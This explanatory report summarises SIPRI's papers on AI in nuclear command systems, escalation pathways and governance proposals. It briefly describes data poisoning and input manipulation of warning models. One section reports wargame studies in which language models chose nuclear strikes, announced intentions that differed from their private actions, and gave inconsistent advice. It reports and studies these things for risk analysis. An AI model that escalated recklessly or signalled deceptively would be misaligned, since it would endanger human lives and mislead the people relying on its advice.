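# SIPRI's Proposals for Governing Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapon Systems

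## The SIPRI papers and the nuclear systems they cover

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), an independent body established in 1966, uses open sources to study conflict, armaments, arms control and disarmament. Between September 2024 and October 2025 its researchers published four papers on artificial intelligence (AI) and nuclear weapons. The papers cover the "AI–nuclear nexus", SIPRI's term for all the points where AI affects nuclear weapons, including AI in conventional forces that could threaten another state's arsenal. Nine states have nuclear weapons: China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

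Most of SIPRI's policy proposals come from the last of the four papers, *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025). Fei Su works on security in China and Asia, and Wilfred Wan directs SIPRI's programme on weapons of mass destruction. Their co-authors are Lora Saalman and Vladislav Chernavskikh. The German Federal Foreign Office funded the research and its accompanying workshops. At one workshop, on 16–17 June, SIPRI brought in outside specialists to discuss how states are integrating AI into nuclear and conventional systems and where they might draw red lines.

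The October report draws on official statements, policy documents and scholarly writing. It includes no experiments, and governments keep secret most of the facts that would show how far AI has entered nuclear forces. Where a government has said little in public, the report relies on retired military analysts (for India) and Western institutes' studies of expert opinion (for Russia). The report is therefore better evidence of what states and specialists say about AI than of what any nuclear force has installed.

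### The four papers

The series began with a paper on the technology, *Nuclear Weapons and Artificial Intelligence*, in which Chernavskikh (2024) examined how far nuclear-armed states might bring newer kinds of AI into their nuclear forces and what could hold them back. All nine states had shown interest in military AI, but Chernavskikh identified several obstacles to its nuclear use: models that make confident errors, reasoning that operators cannot trace, exposure to tampering, a shortage of good data, and unequal access to advanced chips. Some of the paper is now dated. For example, its count of large general-purpose models (109 American, 20 Chinese, 8 British) stops at the end of 2023. The shortage of data is harder to fix, because better software does not add to the small number of nuclear crises on record.

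In the second paper, *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025) examined whether existing agreements on military AI could also cover nuclear forces. They found no framework devoted to AI in nuclear weapons, and the few texts that touched on it all centred on keeping a human "in the loop". (The UN General Assembly's resolution on AI in nuclear command systems, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), followed about nine months later.) They concluded that much of the general material on testing, training and data quality could apply to nuclear forces, though secrecy and the difficulty of verification would hinder this.

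*Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Chernavskikh and Palayer, June 2025) examines AI outside nuclear weapon systems. It asks whether such AI creates new risks, worsens old ones or changes the nature of nuclear escalation. It finds that two uses could push a crisis towards nuclear war: software that advises commanders, and autonomy in conventional weapons able to strike nuclear forces. Chernavskikh and Palayer describe the paper as a first step and leave the larger question open. Carnegie Corporation of New York funded it, while the German ministry funded the other three papers. Palayer later commented on drafts of the October report but did not co-write it.

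The October report combines these lines of work. Su, Wan and their co-authors looked for common ground in how states assess the risks and what they mean by human control, then asked what governance could be based on it. They found broad agreement that humans should take nuclear decisions, but no agreement on which actions this covers. The report devotes a full chapter to this dispute. They propose a set of limited, practical steps instead of a single treaty.

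### Where AI could enter nuclear command

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, networks and procedures that warn of an attack, inform leaders and carry nuclear orders. Countries define its boundaries differently. Su, Wan and colleagues explain that the Chinese usage refers mainly to software and applications for technical command systems, while the American definition includes the infrastructure for situational awareness, planning, decision making and directing forces. In every country, NC3 is meant to give leaders timely warning and ensure that their orders take effect. Discussion of AI in NC3 focuses on strategic warning, decision support and targeting.

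Nuclear weapon systems already use an older kind of AI called rule-based AI, in which programmers write the rules that the system follows. Chernavskikh traces it back to Soviet and American systems of the cold war. Such software is predictable and easy to inspect, but it adapts poorly to situations that its programmers did not foresee. In machine learning, a newer kind of AI, an algorithm finds statistical patterns in large sets of data and applies them to new cases. Large language models, which produce text, use machine learning. The current debate is mostly about adding machine learning to systems that have run on fixed rules for decades.

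Strategic warning systems use satellites and ground-based radars to watch for missile launches. Rule-based software identifies a launch, calculates the missile's path and passes the result to human operators, who check it. Machine learning could combine many more streams of data and detect unusual activity sooner, which might give leaders more time. India plans 50 AI-enabled surveillance satellites, and the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency is paying for labelled images to train software that analyses satellite images. These programmes suggest interest in AI for surveillance more broadly, but they don't prove that any nuclear warning system uses machine learning.

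Decision support covers gathering and analysing information for leaders, as well as the communications that link them to their forces. A decision-support system is software that describes a situation, predicts events or recommends actions to a human decision maker. Automated systems already help to transmit launch orders and emergency messages securely. Newer AI could summarise intelligence, compare courses of action or draft recommendations. The US Department of Defense set up Task Force Lima in 2023 to study military uses of generative AI. China reportedly uses Baidu's language model, Ernie Bot, in combat simulations and to support decisions. Chernavskikh cautions that such projects were still in development and had fairly narrow tasks.

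Targeting means choosing what to strike and guiding the weapon to it. In the United States, Strategic Command and the regional combatant commands nominate, vet and select the targets for nuclear weapons. Rule-based software helps with rapid retargeting and missile guidance. Machine learning could also recognise a mobile launcher in an image, or help set a missile's course when it meets missile defences. The same improvement in finding targets also helps conventional weapons, which is one reason SIPRI also considers systems outside NC3.

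Chernavskikh and Palayer identify two further areas where military AI could raise nuclear risk. The first is delivery vehicles, the missiles, aircraft and vessels that carry warheads. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that will reportedly operate autonomously once deployed. President Vladimir Putin announced in February 2024 that its tests were nearly complete. The second is non-nuclear forces, from cyber operations to submarine hunting. Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States are exploring AI that processes sonar data faster to track Chinese submarines. Such systems may matter a good deal to a state that keeps part of its nuclear deterrent at sea, even though they don't carry nuclear weapons or transmit orders to use them.

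### Stability and escalation

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. A state that is sure it has this capability does not need to act quickly in a crisis. Counterforce, the targeting of an adversary's military forces, including its nuclear weapons and their command systems, makes the adversary less sure that it could retaliate. The SIPRI papers usually discuss counterforce against mobile missiles, submarines and the command posts that a retaliatory strike would need.

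Counterforce threatens strategic stability, which Chernavskikh and Palayer define as a situation in which no nuclear-armed state has an incentive to strike first. The October report defines it more broadly as both crisis stability (no incentive to use nuclear weapons first) and arms race stability (no incentive to build up a nuclear force). Under this broader definition, an AI system that is never used in a crisis can still be destabilising if it leads a rival to build more missile silos.

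A state that fears losing its missiles in an attack may also decide to fire them early. Under a launch-on-warning posture, it can launch after receiving warning of an attack but before the incoming warheads explode. Chernavskikh and Palayer give Russia and the United States as examples of states that could launch within minutes. They write that France has no such policy or capability, and that China and India, which have pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime. However, Su, Wan and colleagues report American claims that China may be moving towards launch on warning. US officials tend to prefer the term "launch under attack" and stress that several independent sensors must confirm the warning, but American missiles would still leave before the first enemy warhead exploded.

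Nuclear escalation, in Chernavskikh and Palayer's definition, is the growth of a conventional conflict past a threshold that at least one side regards as critical, ending in nuclear use. It can happen in three ways:

- Deliberate escalation is intended. A government that believes a nuclear attack is imminent may strike first, or it may use a nuclear weapon to halt a conventional offensive that it is losing to.
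- Inadvertent escalation follows from an intended act with an unforeseen result. A conventional strike might damage part of an adversary's nuclear deterrent without the attacker having meant it to, and so cross a line that the attacker had not seen.
- Accidental escalation comes from a mistaken or unauthorised action, such as a response to a false alarm from a faulty warning system.

The remedies differ accordingly. Better testing may prevent a false alarm, and a hotline may clear up a misunderstanding about a strike, but neither does much to stop a leader who has weighed the consequences and chosen to use nuclear weapons first. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan observe that the "human in the loop" principle mainly addresses inadvertent use. They think this helps explain its appeal, since nuclear-armed states can accept it without fundamentally changing their strategies or weapons.

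### What states had promised by the end of 2024

In an early pledge that explicitly mentioned AI, the British government said in its June 2022 defence AI strategy that it would ensure "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", however it used AI in its strategic systems. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* quotes the pledge.

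A few weeks later, France, Britain and the United States introduced the wording that later texts copied. It appeared in a working paper they submitted to the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 treaty that recognises five nuclear weapon states: those three, China and Russia. In the paper, *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), the three governments promised to "maintain human control and involvement" for "all actions critical to informing and executing ...". A separate point commits them to procedures that give leaders enough time to gather information and consider their options in a crisis. The paper does not mention artificial intelligence, and it presents human control as "long-standing policy". The promise put an existing practice on record and ruled out nothing the governments were known to be planning.

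The United States tried to get other states to adopt the formula but met resistance. It included the same language in a draft political declaration on military AI in February 2023, then removed the sentence before opening the declaration to other states that November. According to the American account that Su, Chernavskikh and Wan cite, consultations with allies had shown that the subject needed "much more discussion".

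States repeated the 2022 wording on informing and executing nuclear decisions in September 2024, at the second summit on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series that began in 2023. Paragraph 5 of REAIM's *Blueprint for Action* (2024) calls it "especially crucial" to maintain human control and involvement in these decisions, "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons". More than 60 countries endorsed the Blueprint, including four nuclear-armed states: France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States. China attended but did not endorse it. The Blueprint is not legally binding, as AFP's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024) noted from Seoul on 10 September.

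China made a narrower commitment two months later. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The Chinese account describes them as "stressing" the same need. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle* (2024) that the two countries had never made this statement before.

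The difference in wording matters for AI because the Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the 2022 formula also covers the actions that inform that decision. Those actions could include using software to sort warning data before a president sees it, but no government has published a list of the actions it considers "critical". Neither text includes a means of verification.

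Five nuclear-armed states, or "just over half" in Chernavskikh and Palayer's words, had thus accepted some version of the principle by the end of 2024. Russia had reportedly been reluctant to engage when the United States sought a shared commitment among the five NPT nuclear weapon states. In October 2025, Su, Wan and colleagues still found no clear official position on AI and nuclear weapons from Russia, India, Israel or North Korea.

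## How AI could lead to nuclear escalation

Even if a state keeps a promise to leave nuclear decisions to humans, AI could affect what information those people receive, how long they have to weigh it, and how secure they believe their own weapons to be. It could have these effects when used in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and also when used in conventional forces that have no nuclear role.

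### Errors in nuclear warning

An early-warning system can report an attack that isn't happening or miss a real one. Better software might make both errors rarer. According to *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a study of automated nuclear systems, more accurate warning would reduce the chance of an accident and make a surprise first strike less likely to succeed. However, Su, Wan and colleagues worry that a state afraid of missing a stealthy, high-precision strike may add AI to its warning system before the technology is mature.

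In 1983 the Soviet Union's partly automated warning system, Oko, falsely reported incoming American intercontinental missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the key officer on duty, judged that the computer was wrong and did not report the warning up the chain of command. Chernavskikh and Palayer use the case to argue for human judgement, since AI, at least for now, cannot exercise doubt or weigh the moral consequences of escalation. However, one officer's correct decision does not show how often other officers would decide correctly.

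Machine learning would bring problems that Oko did not have. Su, Wan and colleagues think the shortage of data on past nuclear crises pushes developers towards large language models. Many specialists distrust the advice these models would give in a fast, high-stakes crisis. It is also hard to trace how a large model reached its answer, so an officer with a few minutes to check a warning may be unable to tell what it was based on. Chernavskikh notes that techniques for making models easier to explain have so far reduced their performance.

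An adversary could also tamper with the system by corrupting the examples from which a model learns (data poisoning) or by feeding deceptive signals to a model already in use (input manipulation). Either attack could make surveillance software misidentify what it is monitoring. Models can be strengthened against such attacks, but Chernavskikh reports that this often makes them worse at detecting new kinds of threat.

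Even a sound AI system can mislead people who accept its output without checking it critically, a tendency called automation bias. People can also make the opposite error and ignore a correct warning because it came from a machine. Soldiers may be less vulnerable to automation bias than the SIPRI papers imply. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), an experiment comparing respondents from the United States Military Academy with the general public, found that the military respondents had better calibrated views of AI and were less prone to the bias. The study also cautions that senior commanders, as well as individual operators, are a source of risk because they decide which systems to adopt.

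These weaknesses may also slow adoption. Some experts whom Chernavskikh cites expect states to keep rule-based software in their nuclear systems because the consequences of a failure would be so severe. Researchers at the Russian defence ministry regard the opacity and fragility of models as a major constraint on using AI in the Strategic Rocket Forces.

### How much an alarm proves

Even a very accurate warning system will produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. The following figures are the author's illustration and do not describe any real system. Suppose that the chance of an attack during any one check of the sensors is 1 in 100,000. The system detects 99.9% of real attacks, and when there is no attack it raises a false alarm in 0.1% of checks. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives the chance that an alarm is genuine:

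P(attack | alarm) = (0.00001 × 0.999) / (0.00001 × 0.999 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

In 100 million checks, the system would detect 999 of the 1,000 attacks. It would also raise 99,999 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be real.

A second channel with the same accuracy, such as a radar that checks a satellite's reports, would confirm 998 of the 999 detected attacks but only about 100 of the false alarms if the two channels made their errors independently. The chance that a double alarm is genuine would then rise to about 91%. Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, accordingly favours narrow uses of AI alongside redundant systems.

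The benefit of a second channel depends on the two channels failing for different reasons. If both run the same model, they may misread an unusual signal in the same way. The table shows how quickly the benefit disappears as the second channel repeats more of the first one's mistakes.

| Share of the first channel's false alarms that the second repeats | False double alarms in 100 million checks | Chance that a double alarm is genuine |
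|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent errors) | 100 | 91% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 50% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 9% |
| 100% | 99,999 | 1% |

Waiting for both channels would also make the state miss more attacks, about 0.2% instead of 0.1% if the channels' errors are independent. The probability of an attack after an alarm also depends on how likely leaders thought one was beforehand. If they already believe that the chance is 1 in 100, a single alarm raises it to 91%. An intelligence assessment that exaggerates an enemy's hostility can therefore make a false alarm convincing, even if the warning system is no less accurate than before.

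### Fear of losing the ability to retaliate

AI could help an adversary find a state's mobile launchers and submarines and guide weapons towards them, which could make the state doubt its second-strike capability. Its leader may then feel forced to act on the first alarm instead of waiting for more evidence.

Concern that new technology could make nuclear forces easier to find extends to the largest nuclear powers. Su, Wan and colleagues cite a May 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, on advances in submarine hunting that draw on AI, quantum computing and better sensors. The report argued that the United States should add mobile land-based missiles in case its submarines became vulnerable. Scholars at Tsinghua University in Beijing wrote in 2018 that China and Russia were increasingly worried about technology for tracking mobile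 launchers.

A worried state can prepare to launch on warning, before enemy warheads arrive, or it can build a larger and more varied force. India now stores some missiles in canisters that allow crews to attach the warheads in advance, and some analysts therefore argue that it is developing the ability to launch on warning. Pakistan has worked on missiles that carry several warheads each, partly in response to Indian missile defences that reportedly use AI. Chernavskikh and Palayer think China's nuclear build-up is probably due in part to fear of advanced American conventional weapons, which they expect to become more autonomous.

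These responses create new dangers. Launch on warning makes a state more dependent on sensors that may be wrong, and a larger arsenal gives rivals a reason to enlarge theirs. But AI's role in this is still mostly a forecast. Su, Wan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet directly linked AI to the warning systems that China and India are building to support faster launches. Missile defence and precision weapons would worry these governments even without AI.

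The fear may also be exaggerated. Citing the political scientist Charles Glaser, Chernavskikh and Palayer judge that key parts of technologically advanced states' retaliatory forces are likely to remain survivable in the near term. Even after locating its targets, an attacker would need enough weapons to destroy submarines, silo fields and many airbases, and a few surviving missiles could be enough for a devastating response. Smaller and less varied forces, such as those of India, North Korea and Pakistan, may become more vulnerable.

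By this argument, a successful disarming strike looks unlikely for the larger powers. But a government that wrongly believes its forces are exposed may still shorten its launch procedures or build more missiles.

### Conventional attacks on shared systems

Entanglement is the sharing of weapons, bases, sensors or command networks between conventional and nuclear forces. American early-warning satellites, for example, detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks and can trigger missile defences. Russia's Iskander missiles are dual-capable, meaning they can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads.

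Entanglement can turn a limited attack into a nuclear crisis. Suppose one state uses AI to carry out a sophisticated cyberattack on a satellite, hoping to disrupt an enemy's conventional operations. If the satellite also supports nuclear forces, the enemy may conclude that the attacker is trying to blind it before a nuclear strike. Chernavskikh and Palayer use a similar example of inadvertent escalation. In their account, AI amplifies this existing danger, especially if both sides believe AI makes such attacks more likely to succeed.

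Some governments' doctrines recognize that non-nuclear attacks could lead to the use of nuclear weapons. France acknowledged in 2017 that incidents in cyberspace or outer space could cross the nuclear threshold. The US Nuclear Posture Review of 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". Russia's revised doctrine of November 2024 lists drone, aircraft and missile attacks among the conditions under which Russia might use nuclear weapons.

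### India, Pakistan and Ukraine

The SIPRI papers describe two recent conflicts in which conventional weapons struck at or near nuclear-related targets. In one of them, in May 2025, India fired BrahMos supersonic cruise missiles at Pakistan. One strike hit the Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that the country had only 30–45 seconds to judge whether an incoming BrahMos carried a nuclear warhead.

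Su, Wan and colleagues say the missiles have AI-based guidance and target recognition, citing a commentary from the Center for International Strategic Studies, a Pakistani research centre. They infer that Pakistan now has a significant incentive to use more AI so that it can respond faster. This is plausible, but they present no evidence that Pakistan has done so. The episode also does not show that AI caused the time pressure, because a supersonic missile fired by a neighbour would create it with or without AI guidance. Faster software would not solve the adviser's main problem, which is that radar shows a missile's speed and course but not what its warhead contains.

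The second case comes from Ukraine. According to Su, Wan and colleagues, Ukrainian forces used AI-guided drones on a large scale in 2024 and 2025, damaging Russian early-warning radars, early-warning aircraft and strategic bombers. Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, used conventional ones to damage parts of Russia's nuclear forces and their warning network. The report presents this as a sign of how AI could give less advanced states new ways to threaten nuclear forces.

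The attacks show that such targets are vulnerable to drones, but SIPRI does not establish how much AI contributed. It does not compare these drones with remotely piloted ones or separate the software's effect from that of careful planning. Chernavskikh and Palayer connect the strikes with Russia's doctrine, but two of the attacks they cite took place in March and June 2025, months after Russia revised it. Russia did not respond to the strikes with nuclear weapons, and neither side used them in the India–Pakistan conflict. Both cases are examples of exposure to nuclear risk, but neither shows the whole path from an AI system to nuclear use.

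### Faster decisions and distorted advice

AI could also influence a nuclear decision through the advice commanders receive during a conventional war. Chernavskikh and Palayer argue that decision-support software can mislead even when it recommends nothing. A system that describes a situation still selects some facts and leaves out others, and its wording or layout may make one conclusion seem obvious. Software can calculate where a ballistic missile will land because the missile obeys physical laws. It has much less reliable evidence for predicting a rival's intentions, and deterrence depends heavily on judging them.

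Speed can work in either direction. If software shortens the time needed to analyse a threat, leaders could use the minutes saved to consult advisers or wait for another sensor. They could also act sooner, particularly if they believe that the enemy's software is just as fast. Chernavskikh and Palayer expect the pace of AI-driven warfare to shorten decisions and encourage overreaction. Whether it does will depend partly on arrangements that predate AI:

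- Doctrine and readiness affect how quickly a mistake can become a launch. Crews that must first fit warheads to missiles, as is typical in China and India in peacetime, have more time to discover an error than crews in Russia or the United States.
- Geography pulls both ways. Missiles between India and Pakistan have short flight times, which increases the pressure to respond, but fallout from a strike on a neighbour could drift back over the attacker's own territory.
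- Launch authority varies. In France, Russia and the United States the leader alone can order a nuclear strike, while China may require a collective decision.

Chernavskikh and Palayer suggest that approval by several people at critical points could reduce the risk from both faulty software and human bias. As with the two warning channels, this safeguard is weaker if everyone relies on the same AI-generated summary.

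### Language models in simulated crises

Chernavskikh and Palayer support their warning about escalatory advice with a 2024 study in which, they write, language models often chose more escalatory options than human participants, but the study had no human participants. In that study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran simulations in which copies of one language model played all eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days. They tested five models and observed some escalation with every one. Nuclear strikes were rare among the four models with safety training. In the neutral scenario, such strikes made up 0.21% of GPT-3.5's actions and none of GPT-4's. For a version of GPT-4 without that training, the share was about 7%. The researchers do say that humans tend to be more cautious in similar wargames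 and real-world situations, but they base this on earlier studies, not their own experiment.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) is a better source for the comparison. It tested 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, and three OpenAI models on the same fictional crisis in the Taiwan Strait. Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 chose 10 and GPT-4o chose 9. The models were more aggressive in some ways, such as being more willing to let an AI weapon select targets, but they were also more likely to hold fire unless fired upon. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference. The game offered no nuclear options, so it provides no evidence about nuclear use. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because they tested older models.

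In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which could be different. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering.

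Deadlines appeared to make nuclear escalation much more likely. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a time limit. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effects of the two. The games also included random accidents, in which the simulation replaced a player's chosen action with a more severe one without telling the opponent. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars began with such accidents, after GPT-5.2 had already chosen extreme actions, and Gemini chose the third deliberately.

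In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) used a different method and found a much lower rate of nuclear use. They asked eight models multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8% to 22%. These rates are not directly comparable with Payne's, because his players had a contest to win and many turns in which to cross the nuclear threshold, while Jensen's models answered one question at a time.

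Neither study compared the models with human players, so neither shows that current models escalate more than people do. However, Jensen and colleagues provide strong evidence that the models are inconsistent. They asked every question five times with the options in random order, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24% of the escalation prompts, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

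The advice also varied by country. Averaged across the models, the share of nuclear threats and nuclear use was 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine, but a change caused by language alone is harder to justify. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game in which models received the same nine-round history in different languages before making the next move. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. A commander who asked such a system for advice once, in one language, would not see that the advice might have been different in another.

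## The governance steps SIPRI proposes

Governments that promise human control over nuclear weapons have not said which actions they mean beyond the decision to launch. For example, they have not said whether a planner may pick targets from a list ranked by a model. SIPRI's October 2025 report proposes six groups of measures to address this gap. Most are modest, but they include a ban on autonomous nuclear weapons at a time when Russia is testing a nuclear-armed underwater drone.

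### The dispute over human control

The United States applies a stricter rule to nuclear weapons than to conventional ones. Its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review commits it to keeping a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and executing a president's decision to begin or end nuclear use. For conventional weapons, a January 2023 Department of Defense directive requires only that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Supporters of the looser standard argue that "in the loop" wrongly suggests a person guiding a weapon from launch to impact, which is nearly impossible in practice.

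The two rules are hard to apply separately when conventional and nuclear forces share equipment. Software that sorts data from a shared satellite might fall under the looser rule during a conventional battle, but under the stricter one when the same data reaches the president as a sign of nuclear attack. SIPRI does not say at what point one rule should replace the other.

Diplomats have discussed human control in more detail in the international talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which began in 2014. The International Committee of the Red Cross argued there that humans should keep significant control over selecting and attacking targets. A UN report in 2024 listed abilities that states think an operator needs, such as limiting a weapon's targets and area of use, changing its mission and switching it off. Russia considers it inappropriate to use any notion of "meaningful" control or to discuss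 "forms and degrees of human involvement".

This does not mean that Russia wants machines to decide on nuclear use. Sergei Karakaev, the commander of its Strategic Rocket Forces, said in December 2024 that replacing a human in that decision was "currently impractical". "Currently" leaves open a later change of position, but the more immediate obstacle is Russia's resistance to other states defining what human control requires.

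Some states without nuclear weapons object to the principle of human control for a different reason. In closed meetings, their officials worried that it could legitimise human decisions to use nuclear weapons, since a rule that only a human may order a nuclear strike can be read as accepting such orders. According to SIPRI, these states' doubts led to the removal of the human-control sentence from the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy (2023), which 58 states had endorsed by November 2024.

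SIPRI does not name these officials or say how many shared the concern, so it is hard to judge how much the concern influenced the final text. It may help explain why the later REAIM Blueprint paired the same wording with the goal of a world free of nuclear weapons.

SIPRI suggests starting from what governments have published about how they would decide on nuclear use. In India, for example, only a political council can authorise nuclear use, and an executive council supplies information for the decision. Russia's doctrine refers to receiving data on missile launches and judging how serious a conventional threat is. Negotiators could ask what software may do at each of these steps and what a person must check. That would be more useful than another general promise, though published procedures may differ from what happens in a crisis.

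### Risk assessments and technical standards

The first group of measures is meant to improve understanding of the risks. Nuclear-armed states would identify the features of AI that they find destabilising, then work out how each could affect different parts of nuclear command and how to reduce the danger. They could do this in pairs or larger groups, separately from the talks on autonomous weapons. SIPRI also proposes a UN study, through the Conference on Disarmament or the General Assembly's First Committee, that would collect states' views on the most urgent risks. Governments could contribute without revealing how their own systems work.

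A state can also conduct a fail-safe review, in which it looks for ways its nuclear weapons might be used by mistake or without authority. SIPRI cites an American review in 2022 and recommends that future reviews cover failures of AI models and threats to information security. Such a review needs no agreement with a rival and may make the state's forces safer, but it will not reassure other countries if the findings stay secret.

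States that already cooperate on strategic matters could develop a common way to assess AI risks. SIPRI cites as a precedent the permissive action link, a device that prevents anyone from arming or launching a nuclear weapon without the correct code. SIPRI dates the development of these devices to the 1980s, but the United States began fitting them to weapons in the early 1960s. The comparison with AI is imperfect because a country can explain how a coded lock works without revealing its codes, but a detailed account of how a warning model fails could teach an adversary to deceive it.

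The second group of steps would turn principles into standards. SIPRI wants all nuclear-armed states to adopt a declaration on human control, and would extend it to allies they might consult about nuclear use. Governments could revive the sentence dropped in 2023 and add principles on careful development, thorough testing and regular review. SIPRI accepts that principles need laws, technical standards or export controls to back them. Because the systems are secret, most of this work would fall to national regulators and the defence ministries that hire private contractors. Regulators could set stricter requirements for riskier systems, as the European Union's AI Act of 2024 does for civilian uses.

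SIPRI's earlier March 2025 paper, by Su and colleagues, is more specific about testing. It proposes that like-minded states first set national standards for testing and evaluating military AI, especially where it could affect nuclear decisions. They would also agree on methods for red teaming, in which testers simulate attacks on a system to find its weaknesses, and might later exchange the results. Allies could start this work together, but the greatest danger of misunderstanding is between adversaries, who have the most reason to hide their test results.

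The October report adds a shutdown mechanism, or "kill switch", and cites a commitment that technology companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. That commitment is a weak precedent because the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below an agreed threshold, which is different from disconnecting a model that a military already relies on. A nuclear force would also need a working substitute. If officers switched off the software that sorted their warning data without a replacement, they could lose the ability to monitor the sky when they most feared an attack.

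### Limits on weapons and conduct

The third group of proposals would restrict what states build or do. One option is to renounce AI in certain weapon systems. For instance, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2023 would have barred the use of federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous weapon system. SIPRI also wants steps to ensure that uncrewed aircraft, underwater vehicles and loitering munitions never carry nuclear warheads or target nuclear infrastructure. It would be hard to persuade a country at war to accept the rule on targeting. Ukraine, which has used drones against Russian early-warning radars and bombers, would have to spare targets it considers militarily valuable.

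SIPRI expects states to resist blanket prohibitions because they want the strategic advantages that AI might bring. It therefore suggests rules of conduct as an alternative, based on two cold war agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union:

- The Agreement on the Prevention of Incidents On and Over the High Seas (1972) set rules for ships and aircraft operating near each other. It required them to avoid collisions and prohibited simulated attacks on the other side's vessels.
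- The Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities (1989) dealt with incidents such as accidental border crossings, hazardous use of lasers and harmful interference with command-and-control networks.

Neither agreement limited how many weapons the two countries could own, or what type. The rules mostly concerned acts that the other side could observe, which makes them difficult to compare with rules for AI. SIPRI's examples of potentially destabilising activities include the Australian, British and American sonar project aimed at Chinese submarines, but a submarine crew cannot tell which algorithm a ship is using to analyse its sonar. Another example is a Chinese radar satellite, believed to carry AI processors, that took images of an American naval base in Norfolk, Virginia. Countries routinely photograph each other's bases from space.

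Rules on how close an uncrewed vehicle may come to a missile submarine would resemble the 1972 model more closely, although a submarine's crew might not want to reveal its position by complaining. SIPRI suggests building on the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, a voluntary 2014 agreement that China, France, Russia and the United States have joined. The 1989 agreement is the closer precedent for cyberattacks that use AI, because it already covered interference with command networks. However, the victim of a cyberattack may take a long time to identify the attacker, whereas a pilot's dangerous manoeuvre is visible at once.

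### Hotlines, forums and helpful uses of AI

The fourth group of proposals covers signalling and transparency. SIPRI believes that the five nuclear weapon states recognised by the NPT broadly accept the principle of human control, but they have made no formal joint declaration, and SIPRI wants them to confirm the principle explicitly. Each nuclear-armed state could also publish its strategy for AI in nuclear forces and commit to using it safely. A declaration endorsed by the UN Security Council might then give these commitments more weight.

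Confidence-building measures could begin with crisis hotlines. Washington and Moscow set up their direct link in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, during which diplomatic messages had sometimes taken hours to arrive. A 2013 agreement between the two countries added a link for cyber incidents. SIPRI suggests similar bilateral lines for operations that involve AI and thinks they could be particularly relevant to India and Pakistan. A call would have done little good in the seconds Pakistan had to assess an incoming Indian missile, but a government could call beforehand to announce a test, or afterwards to explain an accident before the other side retaliates.

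A country using an AI hotline would have to know what went wrong, though. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) argues that a state may be unable to convincingly explain why an AI-enabled weapon caused an unintended disaster, or to guarantee that it won't happen again. The hotline would therefore be more useful if both countries also kept records of what their systems detected and recommended.

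The fifth group concerns where to hold the discussions. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan are outside the NPT, and the talks on autonomous weapons are tied to a treaty on conventional arms. SIPRI recommends using the REAIM summits and Creating an Environment for Nuclear Disarmament (CEND), an initiative launched by the United States. Officials from more than 40 states take part in CEND, including some from nuclear-armed states outside the NPT. In their March paper, Su and colleagues wrote that a separate platform for AI and nuclear weapons could eventually be valuable, but the October report describes a dedicated forum as unrealistic because of poor relations between nuclear-armed states and large differences in their technology.

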